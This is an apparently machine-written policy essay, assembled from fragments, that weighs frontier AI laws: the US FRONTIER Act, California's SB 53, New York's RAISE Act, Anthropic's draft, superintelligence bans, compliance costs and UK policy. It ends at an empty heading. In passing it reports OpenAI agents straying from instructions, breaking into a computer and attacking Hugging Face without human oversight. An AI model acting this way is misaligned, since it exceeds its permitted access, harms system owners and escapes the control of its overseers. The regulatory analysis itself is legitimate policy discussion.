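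The report would have gone to Washington, however. The bill requires developers to report to an Under Secretary in the US Commerce Department, and it limits who may read the reports. It does not require a developer to warn the owner of a computer that its model broke into. Australian officials might have kept running a faulty portal while American officials held a confidential account of the fault. A duty to notify the victim would be a small addition and, for an incident like this one, arguably more useful than telling a regulator.

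The bill doesn't define "loss of control" either. Bonta says OpenAI admitted to more than 80 cases during testing. If every agent that strays from its instructions triggers a report, officials could receive more reports than they can read.

### The power to stop a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary would need a fresh finding to renew it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Ignoring an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. A verifier who thought a model posed an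 imminent danger would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

The Secretary might not have been able to stop OpenAI's agents in July. They carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, as the definition requires, but the attack probably did not risk $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties. The Secretary would have had to argue that agents able to do this could soon do much worse. The power is better suited to a model that testers have found can help build a weapon than to an accident that has so far been small.

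An order also couldn't recall copies of an open-weight model already on other people's computers, because it would bind only the developer and those working with it.

### Liability and whistleblowers

Penalties under the FRONTIER Act go to the government, so if an agent damaged a company's systems, the company would still have to sue under ordinary law. The bill does not make that easier, and it protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits. Someone harmed in a catastrophe could sue the verifier only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, firms might refuse the work, because one disaster could bankrupt them. But a verifier that was merely careless would risk only its licence.

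Suing the businesses involved is hard for a different reason. Lorica asks how a court would distinguish a fault in a model from a mistake by the company that built it into a product. The Joint Committee on Human Rights would put responsibility on whoever is best able to prevent the harm. Under that principle, the developer would be responsible when an agent escapes from a laboratory, but it is much less clear who would be responsible when a hospital ignores a warning in the manual.

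Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs in October about the safety concerns that made them leave, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). People who have resigned can speak with less fear, but they no longer see what is happening inside the companies, so a law meant to bring out current information has to protect current employees.

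California's law protects employees who report catastrophic risks. The Obernolte and Trahan draft of June 2026 had a section on whistleblowers, which *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as the draft's best-thought-out provision. The July bill left that section out, although it would let any member of the public report an incident through a confidential channel. An employee who reported a danger to the government would have no new protection against being fired. This gap is among the easiest of the ten to close, and it is hard to see what the sponsors gained by dropping the section.

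### California's first year

Only California's law has been in force long enough to provide any evidence, and it has provided little. Developers did comply on paper. TensorFeed reported that Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a document showing how they meet the law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, examines all three state laws and concludes that compulsory transparency is the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

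SB 53 did not prevent the incidents of June and July, which happened about six months after it took effect. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state relied on its older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. SB 53 may still be useful, since it was designed to inform the state and most of what it collects is confidential. The state's first public summary of incident reports isn't due until 2027, and a summary that listed no incidents would be ambiguous because the law defines them so narrowly.

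### The case for taking a modest law

The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that people who think frontier AI could cause a catastrophe should support a law this limited. *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Salib, 2025) defended New York's RAISE Act while it awaited the governor's signature. Salib was puzzled by writers who agreed that AI might kill thousands of people but opposed each bill meant to prevent it.

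One of them, Kevin Frazier, had complained that the RAISE Act used vague words such as "appropriate", that its fines were too small for big companies and too large for small ones, that the attorney general lacked resources, and that there might be too few auditors. Without disputing these criticisms, Salib replied that they would count against nearly any law, since all laws contain some vague terms and all regulators have limited budgets. He argued that rejecting a decent bill makes sense only if someone can describe a better one and has reason to think legislators will pass it. In June 2025 he saw no sign of that in Congress.

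His argument has held up fairly well. Congress has still not passed a frontier law, and in California, Newsom vetoed the strong bill and signed the modest one a year later. Modest laws also seem to have provided material for stronger ones. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, repeats SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk (reproduced by Counsel Stack) almost word for word. It also includes the framework, the release reports and the summaries on internal use, and adds audits, verifiers and emergency orders.

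That sequence doesn't show that the modest laws caused the stronger bill. The June draft appeared before OpenAI's worst incidents were public, which helps Salib's case, but AI was also becoming more powerful, and legislators might have acted anyway. Passing a weak law could instead persuade legislators that they have dealt with the problem. A 1983 review of psychology experiments by Arthur Beaman and colleagues found that agreeing to a small request had only a small and unreliable effect on people's willingness to agree to a large one. Legislatures are not much like the householders in those experiments, so this is weak evidence either way.

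Lawmakers can also weaken an already modest law. The version of the RAISE Act that Salib defended would have required developers to put appropriate safeguards in place against unreasonable risks of disaster, with penalties of $10 million to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after lawmakers agreed to amendments that removed this general duty, brought the act close to California's law, and cut the maximum penalty for a first offence to $1 million.

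### One national rule

A federal law can override, or pre-empt, state laws on the same subject, which is a large part of its appeal to businesses. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal framework could help consumers and industry only if it pre-empts the states, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte likewise promotes the FRONTIER Act as a single, clear national standard.

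The argument is strong where states disagree, but it is currently weaker for frontier safety because the three state laws require much the same things. California allows 15 days for an incident report and New York 72 hours, so a developer that meets New York's deadline also meets California's. The argument would be stronger if fifty states each required a different audit. Salib replied in 2025 that Congress could wait to pre-empt state laws until they became a real tangle.

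The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. Its sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois laws as the intended targets. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate the businesses that deploy AI, so California could still bring a suit like its case against OpenAI. State attorneys general could also request the federal reports and sue for the federal penalties. But states would lose the power to write stricter rules, which they used to pass the existing laws.

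eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reported that the June draft would have barred state laws on AI development for only three years. The July version covers fewer subjects, but ARI complains that it has no end date. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it "a bold bet" to displace named state laws when the federal law might not survive judicial review. If judges struck down the federal duties but left the pre-emption standing, developers would be subject to neither those duties nor the displaced state laws.

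EPIC, an American privacy group, has fought every federal attempt to pre-empt state AI laws since December 2025 and contends that no president or agency can erase them (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). That argument does not apply to the FRONTIER Act, because Congress can override state law by statute.

### Anthropic's draft and its critics

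Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI policy publication Transformer, thinks Anthropic's draft is weak enough to do harm. It requires outside evaluators but lets them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, expects the evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available". Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model.

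To stop a model, the department would have to make a detailed case to a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, points out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of not issuing an order.

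The draft would pre-empt the three state laws much as the FRONTIER Act does. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this could leave courts with less power than they have today. Hashim fears that Congress would pass the draft and consider the matter closed, leaving no one else able to strengthen the rules.

In partial response, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the pre-emption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He also suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. That promise is worth little if the first proposal has already been enacted and overridden state laws.

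The court requirement has some merit. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee, halt a company's main product even if the official in charge of AI security disagrees. Hashim himself describes Anthropic as the target of a capricious executive branch. A supporter of safety rules could in good faith want a judge to protect a company from an administration hostile to it. But the judge could review an order afterwards, as under the FRONTIER Act, where the order takes effect at once and the hearing follows. A court that had to hear a full case first would probably have ruled too late for the Hugging Face attack. The one-sided list of harms is harder to defend.

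Salib and Hashim were judging different bargains, which is why they seem to disagree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong law provides 100 units of protection, a weak one provides 20, and no other law exists. If there is a 10 per cent chance that legislators later turn the weak law into the strong one, accepting it provides 28 units on average, 20 from the weak law itself and 8 from the chance of strengthening it. Refusing it makes sense only if refusal gives a better than 28 per cent chance of the strong law. New York's situation in June 2025 resembled this example.

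Now suppose state laws already provide 15 units, and the weak law is a federal one that would displace them and never improve. Accepting it raises the total from 15 units to 20. Refusing it keeps the 15 and adds 85 if the strong law passes, so holding out is justified if the strong law has at least a 6 per cent chance of passing. This case is closer to Anthropic's draft. If the federal law provided 60 units, as a supporter of the FRONTIER Act might claim, the strong law would need about a 53 per cent chance. These calculations ignore the years spent waiting, which count in favour of accepting.

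On this reasoning, a weak law is usually worth having if it adds to existing law, but one that replaces existing law has to be much better or expire. Restoring the three-year limit would make the FRONTIER Act easier to support for anyone unsure how well its verifiers will work.

### Banning superintelligence

Some campaigners think none of these laws addresses the main danger. ControlAI, a British campaign group, wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence, as Alex Sobel's private member's bill would. If nobody knows how to control an AI far more capable than people, a published safety framework will not help, and an emergency order may come after the system can resist it.

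A law banning superintelligence would have to define it before it exists. A test that only the finished system would pass would trigger the ban too late. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, and three colleagues, tries to solve this by prohibiting steps toward superintelligence, including AI that improves other AI and AI that can break out of its environment.

Lorica doubts that a ban on self-improvement is clear enough to enforce. He asks whether it would cover a coding agent that tidies up a training program, or one that runs experiments and picks the best result, both of which are ordinary practices now. In a letter that Burnham read to MPs, AISI said companies were already using AI to build their next models, and that it was highly uncertain whether AI could eventually do so without people. Banning any AI that helps to improve AI would shut down much of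 the industry's present work, but a ban that applied only when no human was involved would be easy to evade by keeping one employee to approve each step.

Salib's reply to Frazier partly applies here. Courts cope with vague words in other laws, and a regulator could fill in the definition of "superintelligence" with tests of particular abilities. But a mistake over that word would do more harm than one over "appropriate safeguards". Vagueness about safeguards may lead a company to write a poor plan or pay a fine it did not deserve, whereas a vague ban on superintelligence may lead the state to shut down harmless research or permit the thing it meant to forbid.

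Enforcement is the other difficulty. Most of the forbidden work would take place on companies' own computers, so inspectors would need access to laboratories, early reports of what models can do, and employees who felt safe talking to them. The committee lists these as the second, fifth and tenth gaps. Campaigners for a ban therefore have a reason to support more modest laws, provided those laws don't stop a later one from going further.

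Lorica thinks a narrower rule would be more practical, at least in principle. It would require a laboratory to evaluate an internal model before using it to develop the next one. He doubts that the laboratory's own assessment would be enough, and asks who would set the criteria. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers could assess the model, since they would already be examining internal use, but someone would still have to decide what result should stop the work.

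## The objection from cost: innovation, competition and capture

Premise 5 includes the claim that legislators can write a workable law at an acceptable cost. Some opponents think any such law will slow economic growth. Others expect it to protect large AI companies from smaller rivals, or expect those companies to end up writing it. These objections need separate answers, because a law could slow growth very little and still help the biggest firms.

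### What the A$116 billion measures

The Productivity Commission, which advised Australia to pause its mandatory guardrails, expects AI to add about A$116 billion to the country's output over a decade. When the commission announced its interim report, it gave this figure under the heading "Regulating AI for growth", so a reader could easily mistake it for the cost of regulation.

The Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) shows where the number comes from. The commission began with an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to make 4.6 per cent of American economic activity 11.5 per cent more productive, a gain of 0.53 per cent across the whole economy. The commission thought this too low because computing is getting cheaper and many firms can buy a ready-made tool instead of building one. It also expected AI to save on equipment and offices,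 not just labour. It raised the share of activity to 14 per cent and the gain to 16.4 per cent, which gives 2.3 per cent overall. It then allowed for the extra investment that higher productivity attracts, which would bring the rise in output per hour to 4.3 per cent. Australia's output in 2023–24 was A$2.67 trillion, and 4.3 per cent of that is about A$116 billion.

The figure is a share of one year's output, so it measures how much larger annual output would be by the end of the decade. It is also very uncertain. Estimates of the productivity gain in the studies the commission reviewed range from 0.5 to 13 per cent, and the low end would be worth only A$26 billion.

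None of these steps involves a rule about AI. The commission acknowledges that it could not directly estimate the effect of AI reforms, and offers the A$116 billion as a benchmark. Calculating the cost of a particular rule from that benchmark would require an estimate of how much of the gain the rule would prevent, which the commission does not give. If the guardrails prevented 1 per cent of the gain, they would cost about A$1.2 billion a year by the end of the decade. If they prevented 10 per cent, they would cost A$11.6 billion a year.

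Delay also has a cost. If AI's contribution grows evenly to A$116 billion over ten years, it rises by A$11.6 billion a year, so a one-month delay to all of it would cost Australia about A$1 billion a year. That is a significant sum, but it is close to the most that a month of extra testing before release could cost, because much of the gain comes from businesses learning to use models they can already buy. They could keep doing that while they waited for the next model. A law that requires only disclosure need not delay releases.

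The commission's best evidence that regulation would have economic costs comes from companies. The Australian Information Industry Association said the unfinished plans for AI law had created a "wait-and-see" effect that discouraged investment. Montu, a healthcare company, said unclear liability rules had made businesses hesitant to adopt AI. But both were complaining about not knowing what the rules would be, and Montu added that a lack of clear regulation "creates risks of its own". A government could reduce that uncertainty either by passing a law or by ruling one out, so on this evidence leaving the question open for years is the worst choice.

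### Apps, start-ups and French factories

California's frontier law has been in force for less than a year, too short to measure its effect on growth. Economists have instead studied older rules, especially the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has limited how organisations use personal data since May 2018.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2 per cent. Few people had used the apps that disappeared. The missing new apps were a bigger loss, because developers can't reliably predict which app will succeed. The number of new apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total. Janßen and colleagues used a model of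 the market to estimate that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps.

Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, objected that Google was clearing outdated and poor-quality apps from its store at about the same time. The number of apps in Apple's store fell only slightly during 2018, although the GDPR applied there too. This is a good reason to doubt that the GDPR removed a third of the apps in Google's store. Google's clear-out explains the shortage of new apps less well, because Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps also halved in Apple's store. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers, of whom one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the GDPR and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already developed. The GDPR probably discouraged new apps, but its effect is hard to measure because it covers any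 app with European users, leaving few unaffected apps for comparison.

Investment also fell. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, compared venture capital deals in Europe and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. After the GDPR took effect, monthly deals for European start-ups fell by 26.1 per cent relative to those for American ones, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The fall was about 30 per cent for companies less than three years old.

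A comparison with America can exaggerate Europe's loss if investors moved their money from Europe to America. Suppose Europe and America each start with 100 deals, and ten move from Europe to America. Europe has lost 10 per cent of its deals, but it now has 90 to America's 110, a relative fall of 18 per cent. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results, so such a shift is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

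Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, later separated investors by location. European deals led by American investors fell by about 21 per cent. Deals by European investors fell by about 13 per cent, a drop small enough to be due to chance. American investors also became more likely to join deals as junior partners to Europeans. The GDPR seems to have most deterred distant investors who found it hard to judge what the law required.

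The third study, *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023), examines French firms, which take on extra labour-law duties when they reach 50 employees. It tests whether firms avoided growing past that limit and innovated less as a result. The data covered more than 150,000 firms from 1994 to 2007, according to ITIF (2021), a technology policy institute. Firms just below the limit were less likely to innovate, and they responded less when demand for their products grew. An earlier version of the study estimated that the rules reduced innovation across the economy by about 5.4 per cent. That figure comes from a model fitted to the data, whereas the behaviour near the limit was measured.

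Regulation evidently affects innovation in different ways. The French rules reduced only small improvements to existing technology. Aghion and colleagues explain that a firm deciding to innovate despite the rules will aim for a breakthrough, so that it grows well past 50 employees. Research on the GDPR that the Productivity Commission cites found, by contrast, a shift from radical innovation to small improvements.

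### How far the studies apply to frontier developers

The app study is the least relevant to a frontier law. The GDPR applied to a student with one app as much as to Google, and it raised developers' costs and also reduced their income by restricting targeted advertising. California's law applies to a few companies and doesn't restrict what they can sell. The study is more relevant to laws like Australia's abandoned guardrails or the EU's rules on high-risk AI, which cover thousands of businesses.

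The studies of the GDPR's effect on investment apply better to a frontier AI law. Small companies often waited to see how the large platforms would comply with the GDPR, because their own legal position depended on it. A start-up that builds its product on an OpenAI or Anthropic model could be in the same position under a frontier law, even though the law never mentions start-ups. A government could limit this problem cheaply by publishing guidance well before the duties begin.

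AI developers have less reason to stay below the revenue thresholds in the American laws than French firms have to stay below France's similar employee limit. A family firm can remain profitable with 49 employees for years, but a frontier developer that held its revenue at $499 million to avoid California's heaviest duties would be abandoning its goal of leading the field. Staying below a compute threshold is easier, so the French result is more of a warning about compute thresholds.

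### The sceptics' case in late 2026

Juan Londono of the Cato Institute addressed *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) to the Congress that takes office in January. He expects some members to want heavy-handed regulation and points out that it would have to survive a presidential veto. He thinks this is an opportunity to pass a light-touch law that deals with the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

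In the Washington Examiner, Londono warned that inflexible rules could stifle AI before anyone knows how much good it can do. He also argued that a government which tightens its rules now will probably tighten them again when more powerful, riskier models arrive. The second argument is stronger, because an estimate of one bill's cost would leave out the cost of the bills that follow it. The danger of repeated tightening is greatest where officials can respond to each new model as they like, and smaller where a statute sets out in advance which findings trigger which duties.

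The first argument applies equally to the risks, which nobody fully understands either. Londono doesn't estimate how much innovation strict rules would prevent, so he is assuming this loss, though the assumption is reasonable for a law that can block releases.

Other sceptics argue from history. In testimony to the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer credited light-touch policy with making the United States the world leader in almost every part of computing and digital commerce. But American companies had other advantages. Jia and colleagues report that venture capital investment over the past decade averaged 0.7 per cent of national output in America and 0.2 per cent in the EU. American start-ups could also sell to a large market that mostly shared one language. Lighter regulation may well have helped, but Thierer's comparison can't show how much.

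### Fixed costs and small companies

An essay in Lawfare raises the objection that new laws may reduce competition by entrenching the companies best able to comply with them. Those companies have less reason to pursue inventions that would disrupt their own business. The public would then lose both the new competitors and their products.

Fixed compliance costs take a larger share of revenue from smaller companies. Writing a safety framework and employing staff to follow it might cost $10 million a year, whatever the size of the company. That would be 0.05 per cent of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion, 2 per cent for one that earns $500 million, and twice the revenue of a start-up that earns $5 million.

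Privacy law has favoured large companies over small ones. Using an international survey, the Productivity Commission calculated that companies with revenue above US$20 billion spent less than 0.02 per cent of it on privacy, while those below US$100 million spent at least 0.5 per cent, a share at least 25 times as large. Garrett Johnson and colleagues studied more than 27,000 websites and found that, in the week after the GDPR took effect, the sites dropped some of their outside technology suppliers but tended to keep the largest. Concentration among those suppliers rose by 17 per cent. Most of the increase had disappeared by the end of 2018, though it lasted longer in advertising.

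Estimates of compliance costs vary in quality. *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023), by The Future Society, a non-profit that favours stricter rules, covers general-purpose models.

| Rule | Estimated cost | Source and basis |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | More than US$3 million on average to make the change, for firms with at least 5,000 employees | Productivity Commission, citing a survey of firms active in privacy |
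| Australia's Privacy Act | A$150,000 a year for a firm with revenue of A$50–150 million, and A$500,000 for one above A$1 billion | Productivity Commission, using overseas survey figures divided by five |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 0.07 to 1.34 per cent of the investment in each model | The Future Society, from a model made before the final text |

Only the GDPR figure comes directly from what companies said they had spent. The commission admits that dividing by five was somewhat arbitrary. The Future Society used what it called very conservative assumptions and the strictest version of the law then under discussion, but also used its result to argue for tougher duties. The Future Society's estimate for a model that cost $1 billion to build would range from $0.7 million to $13.4 million.

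Estimates can also hide the effect of fixed costs on small firms. Intellera's *The AI Act* (2022), a consultancy's study of small and medium-sized firms, points out that an earlier assessment of the EU act calculated compliance costs as a set proportion of the whole AI market, which assumes that a small company pays the same share as a large one. Intellera instead modelled a single company with 150 employees and revenue of €23.2 million, which is a better way to test whether small firms suffer.

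Compliance deadlines can be a bigger problem for small firms than the cost of compliance. The German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, which has ties to a venture capital firm, interviewed 23 leading European AI providers, including Mistral. *Making digital regulation work* reports their conclusion that most organisations, especially smaller ones, could not realistically adopt the AI Act's technical standards in the time allowed. Providers have an interest in saying so, but the Commission later proposed postponing the high-risk duties, which suggests that the concern had some merit.

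### What revenue thresholds solve

The American frontier laws deal with fixed costs mainly by exempting small companies. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, so the hypothetical $10 million programme would never cost a company more than 2 per cent of its revenue, and the start-up with $5 million would pay nothing. Such an exemption even gives small developers a slight advantage over the incumbents.

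The FRONTIER Act's middle tier protects small companies less well. It covers companies with as little as $50 million in revenue if they have also spent $1 billion on AI over three years. At that threshold, the same compliance programme would cost a company 20 per cent of its revenue, but only 3 per cent of its annual AI spending. Investors who have already put up $1 billion for computers and researchers would probably pay the extra 3 per cent. The cost of computing power keeps far more companies out of frontier AI than the cost of a compliance team would.

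Thresholds don't protect small companies that buy from large ones. A frontier developer can pass on its costs through higher prices, or demand paperwork from its customers so that it can complete its own. Thresholds also wouldn't help the smaller developers above them if every developer above the threshold had to hire outside assessors and the largest companies had already booked the few good ones.

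Supporters of regulation also deny that leaving an industry alone keeps it competitive. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) argues that the United States never properly regulated search engines, app stores, cloud computing and the trade in personal data, and that this led to extreme market concentration. AI companies now depend on those markets. Their history shows that concentration can develop without heavy regulation, but not that regulation would have prevented it, since people would still have preferred the social network their friends used. The argument also supports competition law more directly than it supports safety duties.

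### Companies that write their own rules

The theory of regulatory capture explains why an industry might want regulation. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argues that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, mainly to keep competitors out. A few companies that each stand to gain millions are more likely to organise and lobby than millions of customers who each lose a few dollars. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. States where farmers owned many lorries allowed heavier loads, and so did states where railways carried freight over distances too long for lorries to compete.

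Some proposals for AI law fit the theory well. A licence to build frontier models would let the state keep rivals out, and Sam Altman asked for one in 2023, when OpenAI was already a leader. A ban on open-weight models would remove a cheap alternative to OpenAI's and Anthropic's products. Anyone who supports either measure on safety grounds should expect companies to support it for other reasons and look closely at who would write the licence conditions.

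The capture objection fits the state frontier laws badly. These laws apply to the incumbents, exempt small competitors and don't stop anyone from entering the market. Large companies have also spent heavily to prevent AI laws. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. The next year, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a campaign group that started with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act.

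Stigler's theory allows for this, because he accepted that the state sometimes forces regulation on an unwilling industry. A company may also fight a strict bill and then support a weak one that overrides stricter state laws. Critics suspect that Anthropic's draft is a weak bill of this kind. Capture is therefore as much a reason to worry about a law being too weak as too strict.

Regulatory capture is also a reason to worry about having no law, because companies that set their own standards can make them weak without having to capture a regulator. In October 2026 the White House and some leading AI companies published a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono 2026) describes it as a path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step. Defenders of self-regulation can fairly reply that a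 voluntary standard can't force a rival out of the market, whereas a captured licensing body can. A captured licensing body mainly harms competitors and customers, while a weak voluntary standard mainly harms accident victims.

Legislators can reduce the danger of capture by giving a regulator its own technical staff, so that it doesn't depend on companies to explain their models, and by limiting how soon officials can go to work for the companies they supervised. Both measures have drawbacks, and AI companies can pay far more than governments for the same skills.

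### Whether trust raises adoption

Some supporters of regulation say it would pay for itself. The Policymaker's *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* (2025) argues that guardrails and productivity go together. The Productivity Commission partly agrees, accepting that consistent and reliable regulation can build trust and make businesses more willing to invest in AI and use it. If so, part of the A$116 billion might depend on good rules.

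Much of the support for this view comes from surveys in which people say they would use AI more if the law protected them, but their answers may not predict their behaviour. Stanford University's AI index, which the commission cites, ranks the United States among the countries least optimistic about AI, yet the country attracts by far the most AI investment. Australians are similarly pessimistic, but 49 per cent of those in an Ipsos survey had used AI in the past year, slightly above the 21-country average of 48 per cent.

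Studies of actual behaviour in other markets are more encouraging. Miguel Godinho de Matos and Idris Adjerid studied a large telecommunications company that began asking customers for consent in the way the GDPR requires. More customers let the company use their data, and its sales rose. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie studied what happened when Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades in their windows. Restaurants with an A gained about 6 per cent in revenue, while those with a C lost a little.

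The restaurant study supports disclosure in a form that buyers can use, which the present frontier laws don't require. A hospital manager can't compare two long safety frameworks as easily as a diner can read a letter grade in a window. The case for trust is also weaker for frontier safety than for AI in medicine or lending, where customers worry about a wrong diagnosis or an unfair refusal. Few businesses choose a model based on how well its developer isolates internal tests.

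Frontier rules might also protect adoption by preventing an accident that turns the public against the whole industry. After the Fukushima disaster in Japan in 2011, Germany decided to close all its nuclear power stations. A similar reaction to an AI disaster could cost far more than a compliance programme. Nobody can measure that benefit before such a disaster, so supporters who count it are relying on an assumption too.

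## The objection that one country cannot legislate alone

Premise 5 also requires that a single country can usefully pass a law on frontier AI. Opponents reply that a national law cannot reach foreign developers, that developers would respond by withholding their models, and that a country which restrains its own developers gives the lead to a rival, usually named as China. The UK is a good test of the first two claims because it depends on frontier AI, makes little of its own, and has put off a law for more than two years.

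### Britain's missing bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's planned laws, said only that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation".

Ministers then delayed the bill twice in 2025, first, according to press reports, to stay in step with the new Trump administration, and later to prepare a broader bill that would also cover copyright. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 did not mention an AI bill. The law firm DLA Piper notes that the government chose to put AI measures into other bills instead.

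Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister later that year. In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked him to back Alex Sobel's ban on superintelligence, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, claimed that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because the country lacks the power supply and data centres to build it and copyright law forbids training it. He therefore would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

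A lawyer quoted in Breese (2026), *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, thought Narayan overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but the state does not forbid the training. Even if Narayan were right, that would be little comfort, because a superintelligence built in California could also harm people in Britain.

On 12 October the government announced defensive measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Officials would use frontier AI to look for weaknesses in government systems, where two pilots had already helped to find and fix more than a thousand. They would also plan for serious incidents involving AI agents, and would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services such as hospitals and utilities,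 to have AI incidents and near misses reported. Narayan told developers who could not control a model's risks, "do not release the system", but nothing he announced that day would have stopped them from releasing it.

Within days ministers went further and added a clause to the bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, make them test their own models, and penalise those that refuse. Smith fairly objects that ministers introduced such a wide power at the last main stage for amendments, which left Parliament about a day to debate it.

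### The business secretary's case

On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, head of the intelligence service MI6, called on developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before selling them. She compared this to the safety checks on aircraft and medicines, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that such testing should not become a legal duty. He said no country could pass such a law on its own, and one that tried might find it had "lost access to the frontier models". *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) also reports him saying that having rules and nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the players and no rules. He added that it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett,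 *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026).

Reynolds was worried about security as well as growth. Defenders now use AI to find flaws in software before attackers do, so a country without the best models would be slower to protect itself.

His two main points are hard to reconcile, however. If a British law could not bind a developer, the developer would have no reason to withhold anything because of it. The fear of losing access assumes that the law would have some force, at least over companies that want to sell in Britain.

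### Reaching a developer abroad

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee accepts that companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, outside the UK's jurisdiction. Its chair, Liam Byrne, replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. A Japanese carmaker has to meet British safety rules to sell cars in Britain, wherever it builds them. The EU's AI Act likewise applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market.

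The reach of such a law depends on whether it regulates training or sales. Getty Images sued Stability AI for using its photographs to train an image generator, but had to drop part of its case because, as Breese recounts, it accepted that there was no evidence of any training in the UK. A safety duty that applied only to training in Britain would miss nearly every frontier model, while a duty on companies that sell in Britain would cover most of them.

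The clause added in October takes a different approach. Under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, regulators can designate a "critical supplier", a company whose failure would seriously disrupt an essential service. Smith explains that if an energy company uses an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. Ministers who doubt that one country can regulate foreign developers have therefore asked Parliament for a power to do so. That power might not help against a developer with no customers among essential services.

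A regulator also needs some way to enforce its orders. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices and many customers in Britain, so a court could fine them or stop their sales. A company with no staff or property in the country is much harder to punish. Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 under the Online Safety Act, but 4chan refused to pay and challenged Ofcom in an American court. A Chinese developer that only publishes open-weight models would be similarly hard to punish. Britain could forbid banks and hospitals to use the models, but it couldn't stop a criminal from downloading them.

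Accidents inside a foreign laboratory are another difficulty, because the model involved may not be on sale anywhere. Parliament could partly address this by requiring any company that sells AI in Britain to report incidents involving any of its models, including unreleased ones. This duty would have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, since OpenAI sells ChatGPT in Britain. But British inspectors could not enter a laboratory in San Francisco without the company's consent or American help. They would have to rely on documents, whistleblowers and the threat of penalties.

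### What companies have withheld

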